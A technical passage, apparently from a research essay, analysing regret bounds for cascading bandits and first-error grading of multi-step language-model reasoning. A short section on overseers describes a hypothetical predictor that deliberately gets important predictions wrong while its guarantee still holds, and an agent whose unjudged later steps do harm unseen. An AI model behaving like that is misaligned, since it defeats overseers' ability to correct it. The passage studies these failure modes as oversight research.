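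In the second setting, the failure rates add up to 1.2 for the first option and 1.0 for the second. CombUCB1 therefore settles on the second option and loses 0.07 successes each time it makes that choice. Its regret grows linearly because it maximizes the wrong quantity.

Ranking solutions by their average step score can lead to the same mistake. A solution with steps at 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average than one with two steps at 0.4, but a lower chance of being fully sound. The error matters less when every step is reliable, because the product of the scores is then close to 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. For example, ranking by the sum of failure rates favors steps at 0.999 and 0.902 over two steps at 0.95, but loses only about 0.0014 per round.

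The third setting breaks the independence assumption. If items 3 and 4 were independent, they would both succeed only 9% of the time, and the first option would be better. Kveton and colleagues describe CombCascade's success here as perhaps surprising, but the conditional rates discussed earlier may explain it. The learner sees item 4 only when item 3 has succeeded, and in those rounds item 4 always succeeds. Apart from its initial sample, the learner records a success rate of 1 for item 4, so the product 0.3 × 1 matches the true rate at which both items succeed. This works because item 4 appears in only one option, always after item 3.

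In a larger routing experiment, Kveton and colleagues used six real network maps, with 79 to 315 nodes and 147 to 972 links, and simulated whether each link was up. Links with an expected latency of at most one millisecond were up 90% of the time and the others 70%. In each round, the learner received a random pair of nodes and chose a path between them. During the 300,000 rounds, regret averaged over 50 runs flattened in all six networks. It stayed below 8,000 in the three networks with the fewest links and below 30,000 in the other three.

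These results are far better than the theory guarantees. Even with the most favorable values, K = 1 and f* = 1, the square-root bound for the smallest network is more than 3 million lost messages, although the learner sent only 300,000. The experiment does not test the independence assumption, because the simulated links failed independently.

A third experiment used real data with dependent items. The learner recommended lists of movies, half of them animated, from a set of 200. A movie counted as attractive if a randomly drawn user had rated it in the MovieLens dataset. People's tastes make these ratings correlated. CombCascade's lists improved over time, but its regret did not flatten because it never learned the best list. Dependence between items can therefore leave a learner with a permanent loss even when its choices look reasonable.

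### What carries over from web search

CombCascade's bounds apply to a solver if each kind of step fails independently at a fixed rate, the set of plans stays the same, and the grader always flags the first flawed step. Choosing a plan is then mathematically the same problem as choosing a route. The results for disjunctive cascades are harder to apply to solvers.

*Cascading Bandits* studies a search engine that can show any K of L pages. Its algorithm CascadeUCB1 uses the same radius as CombCascade and shows the K pages with the highest upper bounds. Its regret is at most

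Σ_e (12/Δ_e) × log n + (π²/3) × L,

where the sum covers the L − K pages outside the best list, and Δ_e is now the difference in attraction probability between page e and the weakest page on that list. There is no factor of K or 1/f*, and longer lists leave fewer pages in the sum. In simulations with 16 pages and a gap of 0.15, the regret after 100,000 rounds was about 1,290 clicks for lists of two pages and 575 for lists of eight.

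The proof of the CascadeUCB1 bound pairs each poor page on the list with a good page that it displaced, and counts a loss only when the user examines the poor page. This pairing requires pages to be interchangeable, but steps in a plan usually are not. For example, replacing "solve the equation" with "test each value" in plan A would leave the equation unsolved, and there would be no list of values to test. The bound therefore does not carry over to a solver with an arbitrary set of plans.

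CombCascade also has a disjunctive version, in which f* is the probability that a user finds nothing attractive in the best list. The regret guarantee weakens as 1/f* grows, so a search engine gets a weaker guarantee when its best list is better. If that list satisfies 90% of users, 1/f* is 10. For a solver, f* is the probability that the best plan works, so a better plan strengthens the guarantee, and 1/f* is only about 1.1 when the plan works 90% of the time.

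*Cascading Bandits* also gives a lower bound, which limits how well any algorithm can do. It considers a problem in which the K best pages each attract a user with probability p and the rest with probability p − Δ. For any algorithm that avoids polynomial regret on every such bandit, regret divided by log n is eventually at least

(L − K) × Δ × (1 − p)^(K−1) / D(p − Δ ‖ p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two probabilities. The factor (1 − p)^(K−1) reflects the fact that a poor page costs a click only if no other page on the list attracts the user. For lists of eight pages, it is 0.21 when p = 0.2 but one in ten million when p = 0.9, so the bound is informative only when attractive pages are rare.

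This lower bound does not carry over either, because stopping is a success for the search engine but a failure for the solver. Kveton and colleagues prove no lower bound for the conjunctive problem. Liu and colleagues cite one to show that their own bound is nearly tight, but it covers learners that observe every chosen item, so it does not show how much regret early stopping makes unavoidable.

The most useful lesson from web search may be to account for variance when setting the radius. CascadeUCB1's radius depends only on the number of verdicts, but an item that almost always succeeds or fails has low variance, so fewer verdicts are needed to estimate its rate. *Cascading Bandits* uses this fact in a second algorithm, CascadeKL-UCB, whose upper bound for an item is the largest probability q for which s × D(observed rate ‖ q) is at most log t + 3 log log t. In the simulation with 16 pages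 and lists of two, CascadeKL-UCB reduced the regret from about 1,290 to 358. On the lower-bound problem with p = 1/K, its guarantee matches the lower bound up to a factor of log(1/Δ).

Vial, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Cascading Bandits*, show that the difference changes regret by more than a constant factor. They study *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. For disjunctive cascades with many more pages than list positions, minimax regret is of order √(nL), up to logarithmic factors. CascadeKL-UCB achieves this rate, while CascadeUCB1 has regret of order √(nLK) on some problems.

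Their explanation starts from pages with attraction probabilities of about 1/K, where users examine most of the list. CascadeUCB1 needs roughly 1/Δ² verdicts to reject each poor page, for a total loss of about L/Δ. The loss cannot exceed about nKΔ, because users examine at most K poor pages per round. These two limits are equal at the worst gap Δ, where the loss is about √(nLK). An algorithm that adapts to the variance needs only about 1/(KΔ²) verdicts per page, so the first limit becomes L/(KΔ) and the same calculation gives √(nL). Longer lists require the learner to identify more good pages but also provide more feedback, and the two effects cancel.

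The √(nL) result is about search, but reliable reasoning steps also typically have low variance. Suppose a kind of step is sound 98% of the time. CombCascade's radius keeps the step's upper bound at 1 until the learner has about 40,000 verdicts on it, even if every round provides one, so until then the algorithm cannot distinguish it from a perfect step. CascadeKL-UCB's formula gives a bound of 0.998 after only 500 verdicts at t = 1,000. For a plan of 50 such steps, the product of the upper bounds would be about 0.89, instead of 1 with CombCascade's radius.

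For the conjunctive case, Liu and colleagues provide a theorem that supports this approach. Their algorithm adjusts each item's radius to its observed variance, and its regret bound is of order

Σ_e log(K/Δ) × log K × log n / Δ_e.

The bound now depends on the length of the plan only through logarithms, whereas CombCascade's first bound has a factor of K. The general framework also allows the outcomes of different items to be correlated within a round, but it requires the expected reward to depend only on the items' average success rates. Correlated errors would usually violate that condition when a plan succeeds only if every step is sound.

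## When unjudged late steps raise regret and when they do not

In the 20-step example with a flaw chance of 0.1 per step, a learner needs 7.4 times as many solutions to collect a given number of verdicts on step 20 as on step 1. In general, a step that the grader judges with probability p needs 1/p times as many solutions as one it always judges. Some early regret bounds for this kind of feedback therefore contained a factor of 1/p*, where p* is the smallest positive chance, over all options, that the learner observes an item. For 100-step solutions with the same flaw chance, 1/p* would be about 34,000.

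*Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Wang and Chen, 2017) proves that cascades do not need this factor, but that no algorithm can avoid it in some other problems with the same kind of feedback. The difference is how much the reward depends on items the learner rarely observes.

### Changing one step at a time

Let μ_k be the true success rate of step k in a plan with K steps that fail independently, and let μ'_k be the rate the learner believes. The true probability of a fully sound solution is r(μ) = μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_K, and the learner's estimate is r(μ'), the same product with the believed rates. Because r denotes the reward here, p_k denotes the reach probability of step k, which is μ_1 × … × μ_{k−1}.

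To find out how far r(μ') can be from r(μ), Wang and Chen replace the true rates with the believed ones, one at a time, starting at the last step. Replacing μ_K changes the product by

μ_1 × … × μ_{K−1} × |μ_K − μ'_K| = p_K × |μ_K − μ'_K|.

Replacing μ_{K−1} next changes it by

μ_1 × … × μ_{K−2} × |μ_{K−1} − μ'_{K−1}| × μ'_K,

which is at most p_{K−1} × |μ_{K−1} − μ'_{K−1}|, because μ'_K cannot exceed 1. The same argument works for every earlier step. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the individual changes, so

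|r(μ) − r(μ')| ≤ p_1|μ_1 − μ'_1| + p_2|μ_2 − μ'_2| + … + p_K|μ_K − μ'_K|.

Working backwards matters because all the steps before the current one still have their true rates. Each weight is therefore the true probability of reaching the current step, which also determines how often the grader gives a verdict on it. Working forwards would make the weights depend on the learner's beliefs about early steps, which may be mistaken.

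In the 20-step example, p_20 is 0.135. If the learner misjudges step 20's success rate by 0.1, its estimate for the whole plan is off by at most 0.0135. If it thinks every step is perfect, it misjudges all 20 rates by 0.1, and the bound is 0.1 times the sum of the reach probabilities, or 0.88. The actual error is also 0.88, since the learner expects every solution to be sound and only 12% are. Without the weights, the bound would be 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1.

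Late steps can matter as much as early ones. Misjudging step 1 by 0.1 also changes the product by only 0.0135 in this example, because the other 19 steps must still succeed. The inequality gives a looser bound of 0.1 for that step. It guarantees that misjudging a step changes the reward by at most the size of the error times the probability that the step gets a verdict.

Wang and Chen turn the inequality into a general condition by allowing a constant B in front of the sum. This *observation-weighted smoothness condition*, which they call triggering probability modulated bounded smoothness, holds with B = 1 for both conjunctive and disjunctive cascades. Their other main application is a marketing campaign that spreads through a social network, where B is the largest number of people any one person can reach, because that many sales may depend on a single link.

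### Why rare verdicts are enough

Suppose the learner stops choosing a poor plan once it knows a certain step's success rate to within δ. In a run of n rounds, this takes on the order of log n/δ² verdicts on that step. If the grader judges the step with probability p, collecting those verdicts takes on the order of log n/(pδ²) rounds, which is why the older bounds contain a factor of 1/p.

But the weighted condition allows a less accurate estimate. An error in the step's rate shifts the reward by at most p times that error, so an accuracy of δ/p is enough. The learner then needs only p² log n/δ² verdicts, which take p log n/δ² rounds to collect, so it needs fewer rounds when verdicts are rarer.

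For example, if the first step, which always gets a verdict, needs 1,000 verdicts, step 20 needs only about 18, and the grader provides those in about 135 solutions. Estimating step 20 as accurately as the first step would take 7,400 solutions.

This argument covers one plan, but the same kind of step may appear in very many plans at different positions. Adding up the rounds for each plan separately would give a very large bound. Wang and Chen instead group the plans that contain a given kind of step by the probability that the learner observes that step: above 1/2, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. If every step is sound 90% of the time, plans with the given step at positions 1 to 7 fall in the first group, those with it at positions 8 to 14 in the second, and those with it at positions 15 to 20 in the third.

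All the plans in a group contribute verdicts to the same estimate. Together, the plans in the first group can cause regret in about log n/δ² rounds, those in the second group in half as many, those in the third in a quarter as many, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, the total stays of order log n/δ² no matter how many plans there are.

An item needs no verdicts if its chance of being observed is below Δ/(2K), where Δ is the gap between the plan and the best one and K is the maximum number of steps in a plan. Even a completely wrong estimate of such an item's rate has too little effect to matter in the proof. For plans of up to 20 steps and a gap of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.0025.

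### The bounds without 1/p*

For cascades, the resulting bounds are

R(n) ≤ K × Σ_e (576/Δ_e) × log n + lower-order terms

and

R(n) ≤ 12 × √(KLn log n) + lower-order terms,

where L is again the number of base items. The sum covers every item that appears in at least one plan worse than the best, and Δ_e is the smallest gap among those plans. Neither bound contains p* or f*, so the factors of 13 and 3.6 in CombCascade's original bounds for a 50-step plan disappear.

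The improvement comes almost entirely from the analysis, because CUCB, the algorithm Wang and Chen study, uses the same radius and cap at 1 as CombCascade. Unlike CombCascade, CUCB treats an item with no verdicts as perfect, so it does not need an initial verdict on every item. This helps a solver whose late steps rarely get judged.

The constants are also smaller because the analysis adds up small estimation errors more tightly. For the earlier solver with 20 kinds of step and five-step plans, the square-root bound becomes informative after about 530,000 problems instead of 150 million. That is still a lot, but a large model could plausibly attempt that many during training.

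### When the factor is unavoidable

To show that the weighted condition is essential, Wang and Chen construct a problem in which an item's importance does not shrink with its chance of being observed. The learner picks one of L options, each with a single item. With probability p, it observes the item's outcome and receives a reward of 1/p if the item succeeds. With probability 1 − p, it observes nothing and receives nothing.

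An item with success rate μ therefore earns p × μ × 1/p = μ on average. Its success rate matters in full even if the learner almost never observes it. For any algorithm and any n of at least 6/p, there are success rates for which the regret is at least

(1/170) × √(Ln/p),

or √(mT/p)/170 in the paper's notation. With p = 0.01, this lower bound is ten times as high as with p = 1. A second lower bound, for regret that grows with log n, contains the full factor of 1/p.

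The first result follows from a comparison with an ordinary bandit problem. Only about pn of the n rounds provide information. In an ordinary bandit with L options and pn rounds, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(Lpn). Here each success is worth 1/p times as much, so the regret is at least of order √(Lpn)/p = √(Ln/p). The weighted condition holds for this problem if B = 1/p, but then B brings the factor back into the upper bound.

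The large rewards are not essential. Suppose instead that an item earns a reward of 1 in every round in which it succeeds, but the learner sees the outcome only with probability p and never sees the reward. The learner still has only about pn outcomes for comparing the options, so it can miss gaps of about √(L/(pn)), which add about √(Ln/p) to regret over n rounds. This variant, which is not in the paper, is closer to grading, because a late step can do damage even when it is never labeled.

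### CMOSS and the return of 1/p*

The factor reappears in a more recent bound, for a reason that has more to do with proof technique. *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* introduces CMOSS, an algorithm that aims to remove the √log n from CUCB's square-root bound. After s verdicts on an item, its radius is

√(log(1/(δs))/s),

with the logarithm replaced by 0 when it would be negative. Here δ is a setting of about L/(Kn), not the accuracy discussed above. The radius is narrower than CUCB's for items with many verdicts, so the algorithm spends less time on them.

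Its bound for cascades, mentioned earlier, is of order (log K)²√(KLn)/p*. The paper defines p* by the chance of observing every item in an option. In a cascade, a grader who judges the last step has already judged all the others, so p* equals the smallest reach probability.

CMOSS's regret bound thus drops CUCB's factor of √log n but gains a factor of (log K)²/p*. For ten-step plans, (log K)² is about 11 (the paper uses base-2 logarithms), while √log n is only 3.7 after a million rounds. Ignoring constants, CMOSS's guarantee is therefore weaker than CUCB's even if p* = 1. With the poor plan from the earlier ten-step example, p* is about 0.04 and the guarantee is more than 70 times weaker.

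In experiments, however, CMOSS did better than CUCB. In one simulation, the learner chose ten of 30 items with success rates below 0.1 and observed all ten. After 100,000 rounds, regret was about 1,930 for CMOSS and 4,020 for CUCB. The paper also reports a notable reduction in regret with cascading feedback.

The 1/p* factor comes from counting only fully observed rounds, a simple approach that CombCascade's proof avoids. Wang and Chen avoid it too, but their proof requires every true success rate to stay within its confidence interval with high probability. CMOSS's narrower confidence radius does not ensure this, which is probably why their argument does not transfer directly. The CMOSS paper leaves tightening the factor to future work. Its theorem also assumes the learner can choose any set of up to K items, so it does not cover a solver with a restricted set of plans.

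### What counts as a good solution

Whether unjudged late steps raise regret in grading depends on the objective. A flawed mathematical proof is not a proof, so it is reasonable to value only fully sound solutions. The reward is then the product of the steps' success rates, and Wang and Chen's bounds apply as long as steps fail independently. The grader rarely reaches step 20 because few solutions are still sound by then, and those with an earlier flaw already have no value.

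Partial credit can have the same protection. Suppose a solver earns one point for each step in the clean prefix. The success rate of step k then affects the score only in solutions where the grader reaches step k, and at most K points depend on it, so the weighted condition holds with B = K. The same reasoning covers any reward that depends only on the first-error label and never falls when the first flaw comes later. B is then the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

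If the solver instead earns a point for every sound step, including those after the first flaw, the chance of an earlier flaw no longer reduces the effect of misjudging a late step. An error of 0.1 in the estimated probability that step 20 is sound changes the expected score by the full 0.1, compared with 0.0135 when only fully sound solutions count. Rewarding a correct final answer can cause the same problem, since a solution may recover from an early mistake.

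The problem is most serious for agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like run commands or send payments. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may still delete a folder at step 9. The deletion does harm or good regardless of the mistake at step 3, but a grader who stops at the first flaw never judges it.

### A two-plan example

A hypothetical agent that tidies up a company's files has two plans. Both begin by listing the files that are no longer needed and end by deleting files. The list is sound with probability p. The deletion is sound 90% of the time in plan A and 80% in plan B, whether or not the list is sound. The grader judges the deletion only if the list is sound.

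The learner needs about 200 verdicts on each kind of deletion to tell 90% from 80% reliably. With that many, the expected difference is nearly three times its standard error. If p = 0.1, the learner has to use plan B about 2,000 times to get 200 verdicts on its deletion step.

Suppose first that only a fully sound run has value. Plan A is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and plan B is worth 0.08, so 2,000 rounds of plan B add 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 to the regret. If the list were always sound, the learner would need only 200 rounds of plan B, but each would add 0.1, so the total would still be 20. The totals match because the smaller loss per round in the first case offsets the rarer verdicts.

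Now suppose a sound deletion is worth 1 regardless of what the list was like. Plan A is worth 0.9 and plan B 0.8, so each round of plan B adds 0.1 to the regret even when p = 0.1. The 2,000 rounds add 200, ten times as much.

If p = 0, the grader never judges either deletion. When only fully sound runs count, both plans are worthless, so the learner loses nothing by its choice. When the deletion counts by itself, the loss can continue forever. The labels would be the same if plan B had the 90% deletion step and plan A the 80% one, so the learner would behave the same way in both cases. In at least one of them, it must choose the worse plan at least half the time, for an average loss of at least 0.05 per round.

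| How often the grader judges the deletion | Loss if only fully sound runs count | Loss if the deletion always counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | 20 |
| 10% of the time | 20 | 200 |
| Never | 0 | At least 0.05 per round in one of the two cases, without end |

The first two rows show what it takes to collect 200 verdicts on plan B. An optimistic algorithm such as CUCB does not help in the last row, because without verdicts it treats both deletion steps as perfect.

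The middle row is also optimistic because it assumes that the deletion works equally well after a sound list and a flawed one. Wang and Chen assume more generally that an item's average outcome does not depend on whether the learner observes it. Suppose instead that plan B's deletion is sound 80% of the time after a sound list but 95% of the time after a flawed one, perhaps because it asks for confirmation when something looks odd. Plan B's deletion is then sound 93.5% of the time overall, which makes plan B the better choice. But the grader judges the deletion only after sound lists, so plan A still looks better from the labels. The learner would settle on plan A, lose 0.035 per round, and become more confident in that choice as it received more labels.

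### What a regret bound promises an overseer

Even a valid regret bound on the right objective gives an overseer a limit only on the total loss. A regret of 100 over 10,000 tasks could mean a loss of 0.01 on every task or 100 complete failures on the tasks that matter most.

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an extreme case. A predictor is guaranteed a total score close to that of the best human strategy, and it is much better than people at predicting trivial details. It could then get every important prediction wrong and make up the loss on the trivial ones. Christiano considers this behavior very unnatural, but the guarantee allows it. A stronger guarantee would also compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a person who consults it but relies on human judgment for important decisions. He calls this approach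 unsatisfying.

Learning itself can also be dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try all possible behaviors. In the example with p = 0.1, collecting 200 verdicts on plan B involves about 400 flawed deletions. If one of them destroys the only copy of the company's records, choosing plan A from then on will not restore them.

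Plaut and colleagues' learner tries to maximize the product of its payoffs instead of their sum, where each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. With a chance of 99.9% in each of 1,000 rounds, the payoffs add up to 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the chance of getting through all the rounds safely is only 37%. The learner can ask for help instead of trying every behavior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions may make some situations permanently unreachable. At each step, the agent can ask what a mentor would do, and its regret is measured against the mentor's total reward.

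A limit on summed loss is enough only when the situation is low-stakes, as Christiano defines it in *Low Stakes Alignment*. In such a situation, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

He makes this precise with two quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value, assuming the system makes aligned decisions afterwards. Let d be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. Over n decisions, the goal is to come within order ρd√n of the value that an aligned model would achieve. For a million decisions that can each cost at most $1, with a delay of 100, this gap is $100,000 if the constant is 1, or ten cents per decision. If a single decision could cost $1 million, the gap would be $100 billion, which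 is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Christiano argues that this goal is achievable because the total regret is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, and continual retraining keeps this sum small. For convex losses, where the error surface has a single valley, stochastic gradient descent has a regret bound of the required form. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them he relies on a heuristic argument. He first assumes that the training objective measures the value of each decision exactly, and later relaxes this to expected value.

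First-error labels can violate that assumption even when the stakes are low. If steps after the first flaw cause the damage, retraining on the labels will not correct it, however short the delay. Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a system safe if people cannot understand what it is doing, because thousands of small changes can make things worse. An agent whose unjudged steps each do a little harm could cause this kind of decline while its first-error labels kept improving.

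## Reasoning as a tree of steps instead of a list of items

The regret bounds so far grow with L, the number of base items, and assume that each item appears repeatedly. That assumption suits links in a network but usually not steps of reasoning. A language model may write "6w = 30, so w = 6" for one problem, after one particular line, and never write it again.

Earlier examples avoided this difficulty by treating kinds of step as the items. "Solve the equation" is reusable, but it doesn't have a single success rate, because a linear equation is much easier than a quartic. Narrower kinds have steadier rates, but there are more of them. At the extreme, where each item is one exact line after one exact prefix, almost every item is new and a bound that grows with L is nearly uninformative.

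Recommender systems have a milder version of the problem. *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems* (Zong, Sung and colleagues, 2016) considers a system that recommends ten movies at a time out of 100,000, so showing every movie once takes 10,000 rounds. Without further assumptions about the items, no algorithm can remove the dependence on L, because the √(nL) rate of Vial and colleagues is the best possible. In web search, the pages at least stay the same from one user to the next.

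### Solutions as paths through a tree

A tree describes reasoning more accurately than a list. The root is the problem, every other node is a prefix of a solution, and the branches from a node are the steps the solver could write next. A complete solution is a path from the root to a leaf. Two steps with the same wording count as different items if they follow different prefixes.

In the tree, the chance of a flaw can depend on everything written so far. The hazard h_k is then the average of these chances over the clean prefixes of k − 1 steps that the solver produces. Noise also matters less, because a perfect grader always returns the same verdict on the same step after the same prefix. Each node therefore needs only one verdict, but the number of nodes makes this approach difficult.

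With only two possible steps at each node and 20 steps per solution, the tree contains 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 steps and 1,048,576 complete solutions. If every step is a separate base item, Wang and Chen's square-root bound takes about 156 billion rounds to drop below the trivial limit of one lost solution per round, which is enough rounds to try every solution in the tree almost 150,000 times.

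### Two guessing games

Two invented games show what first-error labels can and cannot do in this setting. The figures come from direct counting, not from a published theorem.

In the first game, the learner must find a hidden string of 20 binary choices, each set by a fair coin. If it is told only whether the whole string is right, it can do no better than try the strings one by one, which takes about 524,000 guesses on average. If it is told the position of the first error, it keeps everything before that position, flips the choice there and guesses the rest. Each of the 20 choices has a 50% chance of being wrong when the learner first tests it, and each wrong choice adds one guess before the final correct one, so the average is 1 + 20/2 = 11 guesses. If the learner is told every wrong position, it flips all the wrong choices at once and needs at most two guesses.

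The second game uses the binary tree with 20 layers. Exactly one path is correct, and any step off that path is wrong. The learner guesses a complete path. If the label places the first error at step k, the learner knows that the first k − 1 steps are right and that the other branch at step k is correct. The label rules out all 2^(20−k) complete paths that share the guess's first k steps. An error at step 1 eliminates 524,288 paths at once, while a label that only marks the whole path as wrong eliminates one. The learner again needs 11 guesses on average.

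The two games differ only when the grader keeps going:

| Feedback after each guess | Hidden string | Tree with one correct path |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | About 524,000 guesses | About 524,000 guesses |
| Position of the first error | 11 | 11 |
| Verdict on every step | At most 2 | 11 |

In the string, the right choice at position 12 doesn't depend on the learner's choice at position 3, so a verdict on position 12 is useful even after an earlier error. In the tree, every step after a wrong turn is also wrong, so verdicts on those steps add no information. The difference grows with the number of options per step. With ten options at each of 20 positions, a learner given only first-error labels needs 91 guesses on average in either game. Verdicts on every position reduce this to at most ten for the string but leave it at 91 for the tree.

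Stopping early therefore loses information when the learner will face the same choice again after an error-free prefix and the verdict would be the same there. Many real solutions fall between the two games. Suppose a 20-step proof consists of two ten-step lemmas, each a binary tree with one correct path, and an error in the first lemma doesn't affect the second. The learner needs 11 guesses on average if the grader reports only the first error in the whole proof, but about 6.9 if the grader reports the first error in each lemma.

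How much the solver learns also depends on what the grader tests. If the grader passes step 4 of the rectangle solution because it follows from step 3, the solver can use that verdict on its next attempt. If the grader fails step 4 only because step 3 was wrong, the solver learns nothing new.

### An exponential gap in training

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar gap between outcome feedback and first-error feedback for a standard training algorithm. With outcome reward, a solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With first-error reward, an incorrect solution instead earns a smaller amount, α, for its clean prefix. In a tree with H layers, the expected number of sampled solutions needed to learn a nearly perfect policy is at least of order 2^H/H with outcome reward and at most of order H with first-error reward, ignoring logarithmic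 factors.

In the appendix's setting, every node has two possible steps, and only one path leads to the correct answer. The solver starts by choosing each step with probability 1/2. In each round it samples one solution, multiplies the probability of each rewarded step by e^(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities at each node to sum to 1. The goal is to produce the correct path with probability at least 1 − ε. The full bounds are of order 2^H/(ηH) for outcome reward and (H/(ηα)) × log(H/ε) for first-error reward.

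With outcome reward, the solver does not improve until it samples the whole correct path. After N such successes, it chooses each correct step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηN)) and completes the whole path with that probability raised to the power H. For H = 20 and η = 0.1, the first success takes 1,048,576 samples on average. That success raises the probability of each correct step from 50% to only 52.5%, so the second takes another 396,000 on average. Reaching a 90% success rate takes about 1.7 million samples in total.

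With first-error reward, half of the initial samples get step 1 right and receive some reward for it. As step 1 becomes reliable, more samples test step 2, so the solver learns the path one layer at a time. For α = 0.5 and the same target, the proof gives an explicit upper bound of about 13,300 samples.

The lower bound covers only this algorithm, but the guessing game shows that the obstacle is more general. If the correct path is equally likely to be any of the 2^H paths, no learner with pass/fail feedback can find it in fewer than about 2^H/2 guesses on average.

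The number of samples a solver needs depends heavily on its starting policy. If it gets each of H steps right with probability p, its first fully correct solution takes 1/p^H samples on average. For 20 steps, that is about a million samples at p = 0.5, 87 at p = 0.8, and fewer than three at p = 0.95. Liu, Yu and colleagues accordingly present the exponential gap as a result about problems that the solver almost never solves.

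In the theorem's proof, a prefix counts as correct if it can still lead to the right answer. Only one path does, so a true but useless step counts as an error, even though a grader looking for flawed steps would accept it. The theorem's labels are therefore more informative than ordinary first-error labels, which do not identify sound reasoning that cannot lead to the right answer.

Finally, the proof assumes that the error detector always finds the exact end of the good prefix. The team's PRM flagged the right step in 63.2% of 1,700 incorrect solutions from ProcessBench, an earlier step in 25.0%, a later one in 7.3% and none in 4.5%. The team considers early flags harmless because the reward still goes only to correct steps, whereas a late flag rewards a mistake. But for the learner in the guessing game, any wrong flag is a serious problem. The learner needs about ten labels to find the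 path, and at 63.2% accuracy, the chance that ten independent labels are all right is 1%. With such a detector, it has to average over many labels instead of discarding a branch after one.

### Sharing information through features

In the theorem, each problem has its own tree and each node has its own probabilities, so what the solver learns about one problem does not help with the next. A language model does generalize, and bandit theory has two ways to represent this.

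The first is to describe items by features. Zong and colleagues give each item d known features and assume that its success rate is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but shared by all items, so a verdict on one item also gives information about others. Their algorithm estimates the weights by regression on the judged items and adds a larger bonus for combinations of features it has seldom seen. Its regret is of order Kd√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of items. Vial and colleagues improve this to √(nd(d + K)) for large n.

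Suppose a step is sound with probability 0.99, minus 0.04 if it involves fractions and minus 0.10 if it splits the problem into cases. A step that does both has a predicted probability of 0.85, even if no grader has ever judged one. This could help especially with late steps, since the learner can estimate the weights from early steps, which get far more verdicts. But it works only if fractions lower the probability as much at step 18 as at step 2.

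Both of those bounds are for web search. *Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandits* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to features that change from round to round and to other stopping rules, including stopping at the first blocked link of a path. For this conjunctive case, *Contextual Combinatorial Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Liu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) obtains a regret bound of order d√n × log n, with no factor for the number of items, the length of the plan or 1/p*.

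Their proof uses a simpler argument than Wang and Chen's, which groups plans by reach probability and does not work here because these probabilities change whenever the features do. The weighted inequality from the previous section multiplies the error in each step's estimated rate by the probability that the grader reaches the step. On average, the sum of these weighted errors over all steps equals the sum of the unweighted errors over the steps the grader judges. The learner therefore only has to limit its errors on judged steps, and each verdict also improves its estimate of the shared weights.

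The result could apply to a language model that writes, say, 16 complete solutions to each problem. These are the learner's options, and it chooses one to send to the grader. The items are the steps, each with features computed from the step and its prefix. The learner uses these features to predict each step's success rate, so no step has to recur. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each rate and picks the solution whose steps have the largest product of adjusted rates.

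The independence assumption also matters less in this setup. The hazards alone determine the probability of each first-error label, and the label determines whether the solution is fully sound. If the features determine each step's hazard, labels and rewards have the same probabilities whether the errors are dependent or the steps fail independently at those rates. This is an inference from the chain rule. The paper itself assumes that outcomes are independent given the history.

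Several other conditions would have to hold:

- The hazard must be an exact weighted sum of the features. Suppose the best possible weights are still off by 0.01 at each of 20 steps. With a true flaw chance of 0.02 per step, the weighted inequality then allows an error of up to 0.17 in the estimate for the whole solution, and more labels will not necessarily reduce it.
- The weights must stay fixed. If the features come from the internal state of the model that writes the solutions, further training can change what those features mean.
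- The number of features must be fairly small. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative after about 420,000 problems for 50 features, but only after nearly nine billion for 4,096, a common size for the internal state of a mid-sized language model.

The bound compares the learner's choice with the best of the 16 solutions. If all 16 are flawed, its regret is zero whichever one it picks.

### Sharing information through states

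The second way is to group prefixes into states. In *Cascading Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Srikant and Chen (2024) study sessions in which a system shows a list, the user clicks the first attractive item, and the session moves to a new state that depends on the click. On a video site, the state might be the type of the last video watched. In each state, every item has its own probability of attracting the user and its own probabilities for the next state.

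With states, an item can be valuable for what it leads to. Suppose item A attracts the user 90% of the time but leads to a state worth only 0.3, while item B attracts the user 50% of the time and leads to a state worth 0.8. If the value is zero when the user clicks neither item, showing A first gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.31, and showing B first gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.535. In an ordinary cascading bandit, the order would make no difference. Du and colleagues prove that the best order ranks items by their immediate reward plus the value of the next state. A learner of this kind could therefore distinguish a safe step that makes no progress from a riskier one that does.

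First-error grading is a special case of this framework, although Du and colleagues do not mention it. Each list contains a single step, and a click means the step is sound. They allow a session to end when the user clicks nothing, which corresponds to the first flaw. The solver earns a reward only if it completes the last step without a flaw, so the state has to record the solver's position in the solution. The chance of a flaw can depend on earlier steps if the state captures that dependence.

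For n sessions of H steps, with S states and N items, the regret bound is of order H√(HSNn), up to logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of √H of the best possible. If every prefix in the 20-layer binary tree is its own state, the bound is informative only after about 17 billion solutions, ignoring constants. With 50 types of situation at each of 20 positions and 20 kinds of step, the figure falls to 160 million. The experiments are much smaller. On movie ratings, Du and colleagues used 20 states, 10 to 25 items and three steps per session, across 100,000 sessions.

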